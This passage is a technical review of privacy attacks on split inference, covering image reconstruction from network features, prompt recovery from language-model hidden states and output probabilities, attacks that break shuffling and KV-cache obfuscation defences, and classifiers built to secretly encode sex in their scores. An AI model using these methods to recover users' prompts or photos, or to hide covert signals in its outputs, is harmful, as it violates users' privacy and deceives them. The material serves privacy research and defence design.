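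In a test on MNIST digits, the quality of the reconstructed images dropped sharply at the first fully connected layer, which mixes information from all parts of the picture and usually has far fewer outputs than inputs. He and colleagues therefore recommend keeping at least one such layer on the device. According to their follow-up article, designers rarely do this because they choose where to split the network to save time and battery, which usually leaves all the fully connected layers on the server.

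### Why the copies are blurred

An inverse network trained on squared error has a built-in tendency to blur. Many images can share the same features, and the network must give one answer for all of them. As Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, explain, that answer is approximately the average of those images. The reason is a short calculation. Let $m$ be the average of all images with the features $z$, and let $c$ be the network's output. Then

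$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - c \rVert^2 \mid z\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert x - m \rVert^2 \mid z\big] + \lVert m - c \rVert^2.$$

The network controls only the second term, which is zero when $c = m$.

Suppose the features don't determine whether a pixel at the edge of a letter is black (0) or white (1), and both are equally likely. Predicting grey (0.5) is always wrong by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Choosing black or white at random is right half of the time and wrong by 1 the other half, for an average squared error of 0.5. Training on squared error therefore favours grey, even though no real letter has a grey edge.

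For whole pictures too, a method that outputs one realistic image at random from those consistent with the features has twice the expected squared error of one that outputs their blurred average. Its PSNR is about 3 decibels lower. Attacks that produce sharper images can therefore score worse on PSNR, the measure that early papers relied on.

### Searching among realistic images

To reconstruct sharp images, the attacker needs stronger assumptions about what images look like than that neighbouring pixels are similar. A generative model provides these because it learns to produce new images resembling a large training collection. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. An attacker with white-box access can search over those numbers instead of over pixels, so that every candidate looks like, for example, a face.

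The list of numbers gives only coarse control over the image, however, and may not produce the particular face that the attacker wants. In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) add finer control in stages. They first search for a list of numbers whose image roughly matches the features. Then they split the generator into blocks, run the first block and adjust its output directly to improve the match. They pass the adjusted output to the next block and repeat the process until they reach the end of the generator. The early blocks control the face's overall appearance and the later ones its fine detail, so the attack settles the overall appearance first. At each stage, a limit on how far the adjusted numbers may move keeps the face from becoming distorted.

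The tests used celebrity photographs from CelebA, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The device ran the first layers of ResNet-18, and nobody in the private pictures appeared in those that trained the generator. At three successively deeper splits, the staged search's copies had an LPIPS of 0.048, 0.118 and 0.223, compared with 0.266, 0.413 and 0.642 for the plain search. GLASS, an earlier attack that searched only the generator's inputs, scored 0.090, 0.146 and 0.239, so the staged search improved on it much less at the deepest split.

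The result depended more on the generator at deeper splits. When Qiu and colleagues trained the generator on FFHQ, a different collection of faces, the LPIPS rose only from 0.048 to 0.066 at the first split but from 0.223 to 0.318 at the third. An attacker who trained it on the wrong kind of image, rather than on different faces, would presumably do worse.

The attack also does much worse without white-box access. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the calculated adjustments with trial and error, the PSNR at the first split fell from 33.1 to 19.3. They point out that this still beats GLASS under the same restriction. But the plain inverse network from 2019, which doesn't need the parameters, reached 25.1 in their main comparison, so it would have been a better choice for an attacker limited to black-box access.

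Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a general-purpose image generator, instead of a specialised one. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Each time, the attack estimates the finished picture, runs that estimate through the device's layers, and adjusts the process to bring the features closer to the stolen ones. Lei and colleagues argue that white-box access is now a realistic assumption because many products use public image encoders without changing them. They attacked two such encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, but tested only ten pictures from each of three datasets, so their averages are rough.

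### Generators that need only examples

In *DIA*, Chen, Li and colleagues applied a diffusion model to the black-box attack. They trained it on 40,000 pictures to remove noise, guided by the features. On a network like the one from 2019, images rebuilt from the fourth convolutional layer had an SSIM of 0.94, compared with 0.69 for the plain inverse network. After the sixth layer the gap was much smaller, 0.50 compared with 0.43.

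Scores also depend on who ran the attack. He and colleagues reported a PSNR of 19.8 for their inverse network at the fourth layer, while Chen and colleagues' version of the same method reached 23.4 on a network with the same number of layers. A designer who tests a defence against a poorly trained inverse network could easily mistake the weakness of the attack for protection.

Chen and colleagues found that images were easier to rebuild from the features of vision transformers than from those of convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and carries a separate list of numbers, called a token, for each patch through all its layers. In a transformer with twelve blocks, images rebuilt from the features after the ninth block still had an SSIM of 0.96, so running three-quarters of the blocks on the device gave the user almost no protection.

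Each token belongs to a patch of the image, so shuffling the tokens hinders attacks that rely on their order. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) found that shuffling cut the average SSIM of images rebuilt by one such attack, a conventional inverse network, from 0.70 to 0.25. But the shuffled tokens still carried traces of their original positions. Leggio and colleagues trained a second network to predict those positions, put the tokens back in order and then inverted them, which undid most of the apparent protection.

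The link between tokens and patches also lets attackers rebuild a picture one patch at a time. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) describes such an attack on language models that accept pictures and run across several machines. In one of these models, a 128-by-128-pixel picture becomes 545 tokens of 3,072 numbers each, or about 1.7 million numbers. Inverting all of them together would take an enormous network, so the attack rebuilds each patch from its own token, assembles the patches and cleans up the result.

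FIA-Flow, the attack that Ren, He and colleagues (2025) present in *What Your Features Reveal*, needs far fewer examples than earlier attacks. It uses the compact codes of an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a code and the other expands the code back into an image. FIA-Flow first uses a separate network to translate the stolen features into a code, which would expand into a blurred image. A second network, adapted from Stable Diffusion 2.1, then corrects that code in a single step. Ren and colleagues trained this network by flow matching, which teaches it the direction from each starting code to the code of the true image.

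With 4,096 pairs of pictures and features, they attacked ResNet-50 after each of its four stages and tested 1,000 pictures. The PSNR of the reconstructed copies was 30.0, 29.7, 26.3 and 20.3 dB. A classifier recognised the right object in 71.3%, 71.0%, 69.8% and 36.8% of the copies, so most of the loss came in the last stage. Even with only 128 pairs, it recognised 27.7% of the copies from that stage. The classifier was itself a ResNet-50, which may have raised these figures, because the attack aims to produce images that such a network processes in the same way as the originals. As a more independent check, they used a vision-language model to judge whether each copy showed the same main object as the original. The model found a match for 70.1% of pictures at the first stage and 18.0% at the last.

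### Five modern networks

Perera and colleagues made the broadest comparison so far. They attacked five current networks using ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, with 68,410 for training the attacks and 4,474 for testing. They retrained the competing methods on the same data and improved FIA-Flow by adapting more of its generator than its designers had.

Perera and colleagues predict an average code and the uncertainty in each part of it, including how neighbouring values vary together, then draw a random starting point from that distribution. A network based on Stable Diffusion 2.1 moves this starting point towards a realistic image, using the features throughout. Each new draw gives a different image. FIA-Flow, by contrast, starts from a single predicted code, and its correcting network does not receive the features again.

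The table gives their results. CLIP agreement is the share of copies that CLIP, a model that links images with text, classified the same way as the originals. For the segmentation score, another model outlined the objects in each copy and its original. The score measures how well the two sets of outlines match, with 100 as a perfect match. Neither model had access to the attacked network or its features.

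| Network | What it was trained on | LPIPS | CLIP agreement | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Classifying images | 0.171 | 80.6% | 65.9 |
| Swin | Classifying images | 0.159 | 81.4% | 69.1 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 0.193 | 79.7% | 64.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with text | 0.197 | 79.3% | 67.2 |
| Perception Encoder | Images with text | 0.154 | 81.2% | 67.1 |

The results are similar across the five networks, even though they differ in design and purpose. The attack is therefore unlikely to exploit a peculiarity of one network.

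PSNR, which measures pixel error, barely reflects this progress. On ConvNeXt, Perera and colleagues' copies had a PSNR of 20.78, so a typical pixel was wrong by about 9% of the full brightness range. A one-pass baseline called DO had a slightly better PSNR, 20.85, but its CLIP agreement was only 24.1% and its segmentation score 11.7. FIA-Flow's first stage alone reached 45.1% CLIP agreement, and the complete FIA-Flow reached 77.5% in one step and 79.1% in five. Perera and colleagues' lead over FIA-Flow is therefore small, and most of the improvement came from using a generator.

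One of their tests isolates the effect of the generated detail. When their network takes a single large step, its output is close to the average of the possible codes. On ConvNeXt, this gave a PSNR of 21.87, an LPIPS of 0.421 and a segmentation score of 38.2. With 20 evaluations of the same network on the same features, the PSNR fell to 20.78, but the LPIPS improved to 0.171 and the segmentation score rose to 65.9. The PSNR loss of 1.1 decibels is smaller than the 3 decibels in the calculation above, which assumes averaging over pixels rather than codes.

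Perera and colleagues also attacked ConvNeXt features that the device had altered before sending. In both of the cases below, the attacker had trained on altered features, as a real attacker who knew about the alteration would. DISCO, a defence that removes selected channels from the features, reduced the segmentation score from 65.9 to 60.2, raised the LPIPS from 0.171 to 0.227, and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points. Heavy JPEG compression of the features, which people use to save bandwidth, reduced the segmentation score to 37.7, raised the LPIPS to 0.353, and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points. Compression hindered the attack far more than DISCO did here, but this compares one setting of each on one network, so it does not establish a ranking.

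### What the attacker needs

The attacks differ more in their requirements than in their results.

| Attack | Access to the device's layers | Data and models | Work for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search over pixels | Parameters | None | 500 to 5,000 adjustments |
| Inverse network | Can submit pictures | Pictures of a similar kind | One pass |
| Search with substitute layers | None, but has the server's layers | Labelled pictures of a similar kind | A full search |
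| Staged GAN search | Parameters | A generator for the right kind of picture | 20,000 adjustments |
| Guided diffusion | Parameters | Stable Diffusion | Repeated guided denoising |
| FIA-Flow | Can submit pictures | Up to 4,096 pairs, Stable Diffusion | One step |
| Perera and colleagues' method | Can submit pictures | 68,410 pairs, Stable Diffusion | 20 evaluations |

The operator of the server can easily meet the requirement of being able to submit pictures. If every customer's device runs the same layers, the operator can buy one, show it a few thousand public photographs and record the features that reach the server. He and colleagues advise companies to restrict such queries and to keep the nature of their training data secret. These measures may hinder an intruder, but they do little against somebody who owns a device and can guess the kind of training data used, such as pictures of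 people on doorsteps for a doorbell camera.

Computing power is not much of an obstacle either. Training Perera and colleagues' attack on ConvNeXt took 56 hours on an A100, a processor common in data centres, and FIA-Flow took 103 hours in the same set-up. After training, the attacker can use the network on every user's features.

Perera and colleagues' method works only on features laid out like the image, with each position describing the corresponding part. Convolutional networks and vision transformers normally produce such features, but a fully connected layer destroys the layout. Their results therefore do not test the advice to keep such a layer on the device.

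### Which details are real

When the features don't determine a detail, the generator fills it in with whatever was common in its training pictures. If the features show a car's dashboard but not its colour, the copy may have a black steering wheel because most steering wheels are black. The guess will often be right, but it tells the attacker nothing about this particular car.

The risk that an attack invents detail hardly matters at early layers. FIA-Flow's reconstructions from the first stage of ResNet-50 had a PSNR of 30 dB, so a typical pixel was wrong by about 3% of the brightness range, which leaves little room for invention. The risk matters more for deep layers and altered features, where the newest attacks have made the most visible progress.

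Part of that progress is certainly genuine. At the last stage of ResNet-50, FIA-Flow's first network alone produced copies with a PSNR of 20.36, and the classifier recognised 4.4% of them. Adding the generator left the PSNR almost unchanged at 20.31 but raised recognition to 36.8%. The generator worked only from the first network's output, so by the data-processing inequality the evidence about the object must already have been in the blurred copies, in a form that the classifier could not use until the generator converted it.

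The same step also adds detail with no basis in the features, and a viewer can't tell this from the image's quality. In Perera and colleagues' comparison, a diffusion method called FeatInv scored best on all five networks on a measure that rates image quality without using the original. But its LPIPS, which measures perceptual difference from the original, was 0.346 on ConvNeXt, twice that of their own method. *Visual Privacy Auditing with Diffusion Models* (2024) examined how reconstructions changed as more noise was added to the original. With little noise, they were faithful. With more, they departed from the original but kept its general category, colours or the person's gender. With still more, they were unrelated to it. A diffusion model generates the kinds of picture it has learned, so even an unrelated reconstruction can look like a proper photograph.

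When the device drops some tokens to save bandwidth, Leggio and colleagues' attack uses a network to fill in the missing ones from those that remain, so it is easy to tell which parts of the image are guesses. The network will probably fill in a patch of plain sky accurately, but it is unlikely to recover a house number from the surrounding bricks.

Perera and colleagues' agreement tests partly address this doubt. CLIP and the segmentation model are independent of the attacked network, so an image cannot score well merely by reproducing that network's features. The 80.6% CLIP agreement is good evidence that the kind of object survives. The segmentation results are in some ways more revealing, because much of the information about each object's outline also survived, even though a classifier doesn't obviously need it to name the picture. Neither test checks whether a face belongs to the right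 person or a sign has the right words. Qiu and colleagues' experiments on faces leave a similar gap, since they measured image similarity but not whether anyone could identify the person.

Another test by Perera and colleagues runs the copy through the attacked network and compares its features with the stolen ones. This detects copies that contradict the features, but it cannot detect errors in details that the features do not determine, because every version of such a detail passes. The DISCO results fit this explanation, since the distance between the features was 0.053 with the defence and 0.052 without it, although the copies made with the defence matched the originals less well on every other measure.

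A useful comparison for each copy is the best guess an attacker could make without any features. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use this baseline for attacks on training data. They divide the attacker's error by the error of the best guess from the general distribution of pictures, so a ratio of 1 means the attacker has learned nothing useful. The error can be measured on whatever part of the picture matters, such as one region or attribute. For split inference, a similar test could measure how often the generator gets a licence plate or hair colour right with and without the features. Perera and colleagues report no baseline without features.

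Attackers could also look for guessed details themselves by generating several images from the same features. A detail that changes between images is a guess, but one that stays the same may come from the features or may be something the generator nearly always draws, like the black steering wheel. Perera and colleagues generated five images for each set of features, but they averaged the scores and did not examine which details stayed the same. FIA-Flow produces only one image, so attackers using it cannot make this check.

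## Experiments that recover text from hidden states and output probabilities

An attacker can check recovered text, but not the guessed details that a rebuilt photograph may contain. A language model receives a prompt as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 50,257 tokens. If an attack produces something close to a token, the attacker can replace it with the nearest real token, run that token through the model and compare the result with the stolen features. If they match, the attacker has recovered the exact token, provided that no other prompt gives the same features.

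### Why different prompts have different states

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. At each layer, their features consist of one list of numbers per token, called a hidden state. Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that these models produce different hidden states at the last token for different prompts, with probability one over the random parameters from which training starts.

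The proof takes two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the model's parameters $\theta$ as the variable. If $r(s;\theta)$ is the last token's state, the squared distance between the two states is

$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2.$$

Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness that polynomials also have, so $h$ is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $x^2 - 1$ is zero only at 1 and −1, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either. So it is enough to find one setting of the parameters that gives the two prompts different states. If their last tokens differ, a setting that passes the last token straight through works. If they differ only earlier, one attention head, a part that copies information between positions, can copy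 from the first position where they differ.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, has zero probability of moving the parameters to a point where two prompts collide in any finite number of steps. Each step is also a real-analytic map, which can stretch or bend a region of possible parameters but cannot squash a region that has volume into a set that has none.

The theorem requires smooth activation functions, a finite vocabulary, a limit on prompt length and training steps of ordinary size. Someone could still make two prompts produce the same state by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic, but real models store numbers with limited precision. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a state has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more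 4,000-token prompts than possible last states, and some prompts must share one. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so this is little evidence of whether prompts people write share states.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts, drawn from 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and found no collisions in any of six models. The closest last-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs, again finding no collisions.

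### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

The theorem establishes that the last state identifies the prompt, but it doesn't provide a way to find the prompt. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, makes the search manageable by using the states at every position. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, the prompt is "ab", and each state is a single number. The attacker has the model's parameters and has stolen the states 2 and 7.

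1. They run a, b and c through the model separately and get 2, 3 and 5. Only a matches the first stolen state, so the prompt starts with a.
2. They run "aa", "ab" and "ac" and look at the second state of each, which is 4, 7 or 9. Only "ab" matches, so the second letter is b.

This takes at most six trials, three for each position. An attacker with only the last state, 7, could not confirm the first letter before guessing the second, and might have to try all nine two-letter prompts. For a 20-token prompt to GPT-2, SIPIT needs at most about a million trials, while there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

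SIPIT also tolerates some error in the stolen states. In the first step, the two closest candidates are 1 apart, so the right one stays nearest if the error is less than 0.5. In general, SIPIT always succeeds if the error at each position is less than half the smallest gap between candidates.

SIPIT tries the most likely tokens first, using gradients, which show how a small change in the input would affect the hidden state. It recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour.

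Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, had already used similar token-by-token matching. Because the same floating-point computation can give slightly different results on different hardware, they accepted a candidate token once its state was close enough to the stolen one. They also used a language model to suggest likely tokens to try first, which cut the average number of trials per position to about 100 and the time for a 50-token prompt to about two minutes. The attack perfectly recovered at least 99.7% of 1,000 prompts at every layer they tested in Llama-3.1-8B, and all of them in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller Google model.

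*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) describes a different search. For each position, the method adjusts a list of numbers until it produces the right hidden state, then looks for a real token nearby. On 100 ten-token prompts to the smallest GPT-2, it recovered 73% exactly. Searching for longer and testing up to 10,000 nearby tokens instead of 2,000 raised this to 96%. SIPIT recovered all 100 and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 17.8 for the basic version of Słowikowski and Majewski's method.

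Most of the slower method's mistakes were on very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose numbers lie close to those of many other tokens. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover, so a recovered prompt that fails the exact-match test may still contain everything sensitive in the original. The attacker can also tell when a recovery has failed, because a wrong token leaves a mismatch between the computed and stolen states. By the end of the prompt, the total mismatch in a failed recovery was about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a correct one.

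### Attackers who do not have the parameters

*Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) studies systems such as Petals, which splits a model's layers across several participants' computers. The attacker runs some of the layers, receives hidden states from other people's prompts and can submit prompts, but does not know the parameters on other participants' machines.

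The attack works because each hidden state depends mostly on its own token. Changing "dog" to "cat" in "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" changed the state at that word a lot and the later states only slightly. The attacker can therefore train a classifier to identify the token behind each state separately, so a wrong guess for one token does not cause errors in the others.

Luo and colleagues tested three settings:

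- With unlimited queries and sample text similar to the victim's, the attacker recovered over 90% of tokens at every layer tested.
- With unlimited queries but a different type of sample text, many of the victim's tokens never appeared in training. The attacker filled the gaps with random sequences ending in the missing tokens, and accuracy was usually above 90%. On prompts containing personal details, it fell to about 81% at the last layers of two models.
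- With no sample text and as little as one query token per vocabulary entry, accuracy was typically above 50% but much lower in late layers.

These figures measure accuracy per token, not per prompt. If errors were independent, an attack with 90% accuracy would reproduce a 20-token prompt perfectly only 12% of the time. But an attacker rarely needs a perfect copy, and Luo and colleagues consider 40% accuracy enough to reveal the main concepts.

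*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) suggests that running more layers on the user's device makes text harder to recover. An attacker recovered about 59% of tokens when the device ran two layers and 35% when it ran eight. This protection assumes that the server does not know the device's layers, but anyone can download the layers of a public model. Cunningham therefore says that the device's layers would have to differ from the published ones. Even then, Luo and colleagues' results suggest that an attacker who can submit prompts through those layers could recover much more than 35% of tokens.

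Text embeddings give the attacker less information because an embedding model turns a whole passage into one list of numbers. Search systems use these lists to find passages with similar meanings. Vec2Text, an attack on embeddings, trains a model to guess the text and then repeatedly correct the guess so that its embedding moves closer to the stolen one. When Luo and colleagues adapted Vec2Text to the hidden states of Llama-3.2, it recovered 32% of tokens at an early layer and 15% at the last. The reconstructions kept some of the meaning but got names and dates wrong. Because Vec2Text was designed for embeddings, these figures probably understate the risk to ordinary embeddings.

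### Shuffling the states

Secure multi-party computation can hide the states, but it is slow, especially for a transformer's nonlinear functions. Several schemes save time by shuffling the numbers in the states and revealing them in shuffled form to compute those functions. They rely on the huge number of possible orders to protect the states. *CENTAUR* (2024) points out that 768 numbers have 768! possible orders, which is almost 1,900 digits long. *PermLLM* (2024) makes a similar argument, with more than $2^{117}$ orders for one of its shuffles.

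Thomas and colleagues overcame this without guessing the order. If a scheme shuffles the numbers within a state, the attacker sorts both the stolen state and each candidate before comparing them. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). If the scheme also shuffles the positions, the attacker first looks for a state that a single token could have produced. Only the state from the first position fits, since every later state also depends on earlier tokens. The attacker then looks for a state that this token and one more could have produced, and so on. Against both shuffles, the attack recovered at least 99.0% of prompts perfectly on Gemma and 97.6% on Llama.

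*CENTAUR* and a related scheme, STIP, also hide the table that turns tokens into numbers. Thomas and colleagues note that many models reuse this table, transposed, as their output layer, which the server has in shuffled form. The case against *PermLLM* is less clear because, according to its security analysis, the shuffled values go to the user, not the model's provider. If so, undoing the shuffle would show the user only their own prompt.

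STIP and CENTAUR also cite a theorem that shuffled data has a low average statistical correlation with the original. Correlation is the wrong measure when the attacker can compute every candidate token's hidden state, because a single number can be enough to identify the right token, even if that number looks unrelated to the text.

### What noise and rounding change

Thomas and colleagues next tested whether noise or rounding would stop the attack on Gemma. They added noise to the numbers representing the input tokens, put a random entry before the prompt, or rounded the model from 16 bits to 8 or 4. The table shows the overlap between recovered and original text at whichever layer leaked most, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the modified model's score on a general benchmark relative to the unchanged model's score.

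| Change | Overlap, states not shuffled | Overlap, both shuffles | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |
| Random entry before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |

Scores slightly above 100% reflect random variation in the benchmark. Noise alone did little to stop the attack, even at a level that ruined the model, but a small amount of noise combined with shuffling the positions nearly defeated it. This is probably because an attacker who knows the order can recover from a mistake, since the next state still depends mostly on the next token. When the positions are shuffled, a mistake also makes the next state hard to find. Thomas and colleagues caution that a better attack might still work against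 the combination. Designers can also pair noise with protected hardware.

Rounding the model is a weak defence because the rounded model still gives different prompts different states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models rounded to 8 or 4 bits, and SIPIT recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from each of two 4-bit models. If the states are instead rounded before being sent, SIPIT is still certain to work as long as the rounding error is less than half the gap between candidates. Coarser rounding could merge the states of different prompts, and then no algorithm could distinguish those prompts using the states alone.

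### Secret transformations

Two schemes from 2026 use secrets more elaborate than a shuffle. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AloePri, which is designed for commercial services and stops the attacker from simply running candidate tokens through the model. The user's organisation replaces every token with another according to a secret table, as in a substitution cipher. It also transforms the model's parameters to match the new tokens and adds noise to hide the table. The server runs the transformed model and returns an answer that only the user can decode.

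AloePri lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters, by at most 3.5 percentage points, and the tested attacks recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. A fixed substitution preserves differences in token frequency, which people use to break simple ciphers, so Lin and colleagues included an attack that uses them. Their results don't rule out a new attack that exploits the structure of the transformation.

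An attack of that type broke KV-Cloak, which protects the KV cache, the numbers that a language model stores about earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. KV-Cloak divides the cache into blocks with one row per token. It applies secret transformations to each block, adds a secret marker to one row and shuffles the rows. The shuffle is new for every block, but the other secrets stay the same across requests.

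Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, defeated the shuffle by submitting a prompt that repeats a single token. In the first layer, all the rows in a block are then identical, so shuffling them changes nothing except the position of the marker. A block of four rows has 24 possible orders but only four possible results:

$$C_j = uw^{\top} + s_j a^{\top}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 4.$$

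The first term comes from the repeated token and is the same in every result. The second comes from the marker $a$ and the secret column $s_j$ for the marker's position. Subtracting one result from another removes the first term and leaves $(s_i - s_j)a^{\top}$. The attacker can use this difference to work out the marker and then the other secrets.

The attacker can then undo the transformations on other users' blocks and look up each row in a list of what every token produces in the first layer. On 3,000 real prompts, this recovered all the tokens in each block but not their order. A language model then put them in a plausible order, and the result was usually close in meaning to the original. Even without their order, the tokens were enough in 100 synthetic tests to pick the right password, card number or other sensitive value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time.

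The attack works only if the attacker's and victim's requests share the same secrets, and Yi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens in real services. Changing the secrets stops an attacker from applying what they learned to later requests. Yi and colleagues recommend replacing the transformations with ordinary encryption of the stored cache. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) propose another approach, Cascade, which divides the prompt's tokens among several parties. They found that it resisted their own matching attack and earlier ones.

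### Working back from the next-token probabilities

A language model's output probabilities also depend on the whole prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) replaced one word in Wikipedia passages with a synonym and found that the next-token probabilities still differed many words later. Much of the difference was in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens. They trained a second language model to reconstruct prompts from the full list of probabilities, and it recovered 23% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly.

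Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, showed that a small part of the list contains everything in the final hidden state. The model computes the probability of token $i$ as $p_i = e^{w_i \cdot h}/Z$, where $h$ is the final state, $w_i$ is a fixed list of numbers for that token, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Comparing two tokens removes $Z$:

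$$\log p_i - \log p_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot h.$$

Each comparison gives one linear equation for $h$. If the state has 4,096 numbers, 4,097 suitable probabilities are enough to determine it. An attacker who does not know the $w_i$ still gets a fixed linear transformation of the state, which is good enough for training.

Exact probabilities therefore identify the prompt in principle, by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem. But SIPIT needs the state at every prompt token, and the probabilities give it only at the end of the prompt and at each token of the answer. The attacker has to train a model to guess the prompt instead. Nazir and colleagues recovered 51% of Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly, using probabilities from 64 steps of the answer. The rate was 60% for requests to write code and 13% for a collection of conversational prompts, and neither type was in the training data. On the newer Llama 3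 Instruct, the rate was 33% for prompts like those in training, using 32 steps.

The attacker must see the probabilities, and many services return only the top few or none. But some let customers raise a chosen token's score, and Morris and colleagues worked out each hidden probability by finding how far they had to raise its token's score before the model chose it. This method needs many queries with the same hidden prompt. That is possible for the fixed instructions that a company puts before every conversation, but not for another user's prompt, which the service normally runs once. Rounding the probabilities to a few decimal places would turn most of them into zero and remove much of the trace that Morris and colleagues found.

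Returning only sampled text makes recovery harder but does not prevent it. In Morris and colleagues' tests, a model trained on text answers recovered no prompts exactly, although it got many of the words right. A later text-only method reached 21% in Nazir and colleagues' comparison.

In principle, text alone can also identify a hidden prompt if there are enough answers, because no other prompt predicts them as well on average. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) proved this under mild conditions in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, but they know of no practical way to find the exact prompt. They ran an approximate search on 10,000 answers from a model with hidden instructions to love a particular animal. Although the answers contained only number sequences, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. An observer who sees one answer to a user's prompt has far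 less evidence, unless the answer repeats what the user wrote.

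## Experiments that read hidden attributes from features and answers

An observer may need only one fact about a photograph or prompt, such as the race of the person shown, rather than a copy of it. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, tested whether a model's features reveal such facts even though nobody trained the model to detect them, an effect they call overlearning.

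### What features reveal beyond the task

The attacker collects inputs labelled with the attribute, runs them through the device's layers, and trains a small classifier to predict the attribute from the features. This requires only black-box access. Song and Shmatikov attacked the last hidden layer, which reduces a face to 64 numbers and might be expected to retain little beyond what the task needs. The table compares the attack's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common value.

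| Model's task | Hidden attribute | Guessing | Attack on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Sex, from a face | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor, from a photograph | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| Author's age, from a tweet | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Review score, from a Yelp review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
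| Mortality risk, from medical records | Age band | 16.0% | 32.5% |

The tasks explain little of this leakage. Race and sex were almost uncorrelated in the first set of faces. In the second set, knowing a person's sex would rule out about half of the 500 people, which is far from enough to raise the accuracy from 1.4% to 33.7%.

Song and Shmatikov also retrained the sex classifier on faces of a single race, which removed variation in race from the training data. When they then gave it faces of four races, its features still revealed race with 61 to 62% accuracy, whichever race they had used for training. Their explanation is that the features useful for telling faces apart serve many purposes. A network trained to recognise sex and one trained to recognise race or identity developed very similar early layers. Designers can train a network to remove an attribute from its features, but only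 if they have thought of that attribute in advance.

The attack requires a lot of labelled data. In the identity test, the attacker had about 59 labelled photographs of each person and could recognise only those people. A social network could easily have this much data, but an intruder who steals features from a server probably would not. The race predictions are also wrong more than a third of the time, so they are more informative about a large group of users than about any one of them.

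### A smile detector that also encodes sex

If the features stay hidden, an observer may have only the output scores. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) trained an ordinary smile detector on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and it was 92.15% accurate. Predicting sex from its scores was right 68.2% of the time, but always answering "female" would have been right for 66.7% of the training pictures, so the scores showed little sign of overlearning.

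In a follow-up experiment, classifiers were trained to deliberately encode a second, sensitive attribute in their scores. Such an "honest-but-curious" classifier still does its stated task accurately, and only its supplier knows how to read the hidden attribute.

The simplest construction combines two classifiers. Let $y$ be 1 if the first predicts a smile and 0 if not, and let $s$ be 1 if the second predicts a man and 0 if a woman. The model returns

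$$\hat{y} = 0.8\,y + 0.2\,s.$$

The score is 0 for an unsmiling woman, 0.2 for an unsmiling man, 0.8 for a smiling woman and 1 for a smiling man. The app reports a smile whenever the score is above 0.5, so the detector appears to the user to work correctly. The supplier can read the person's sex from the exact score.

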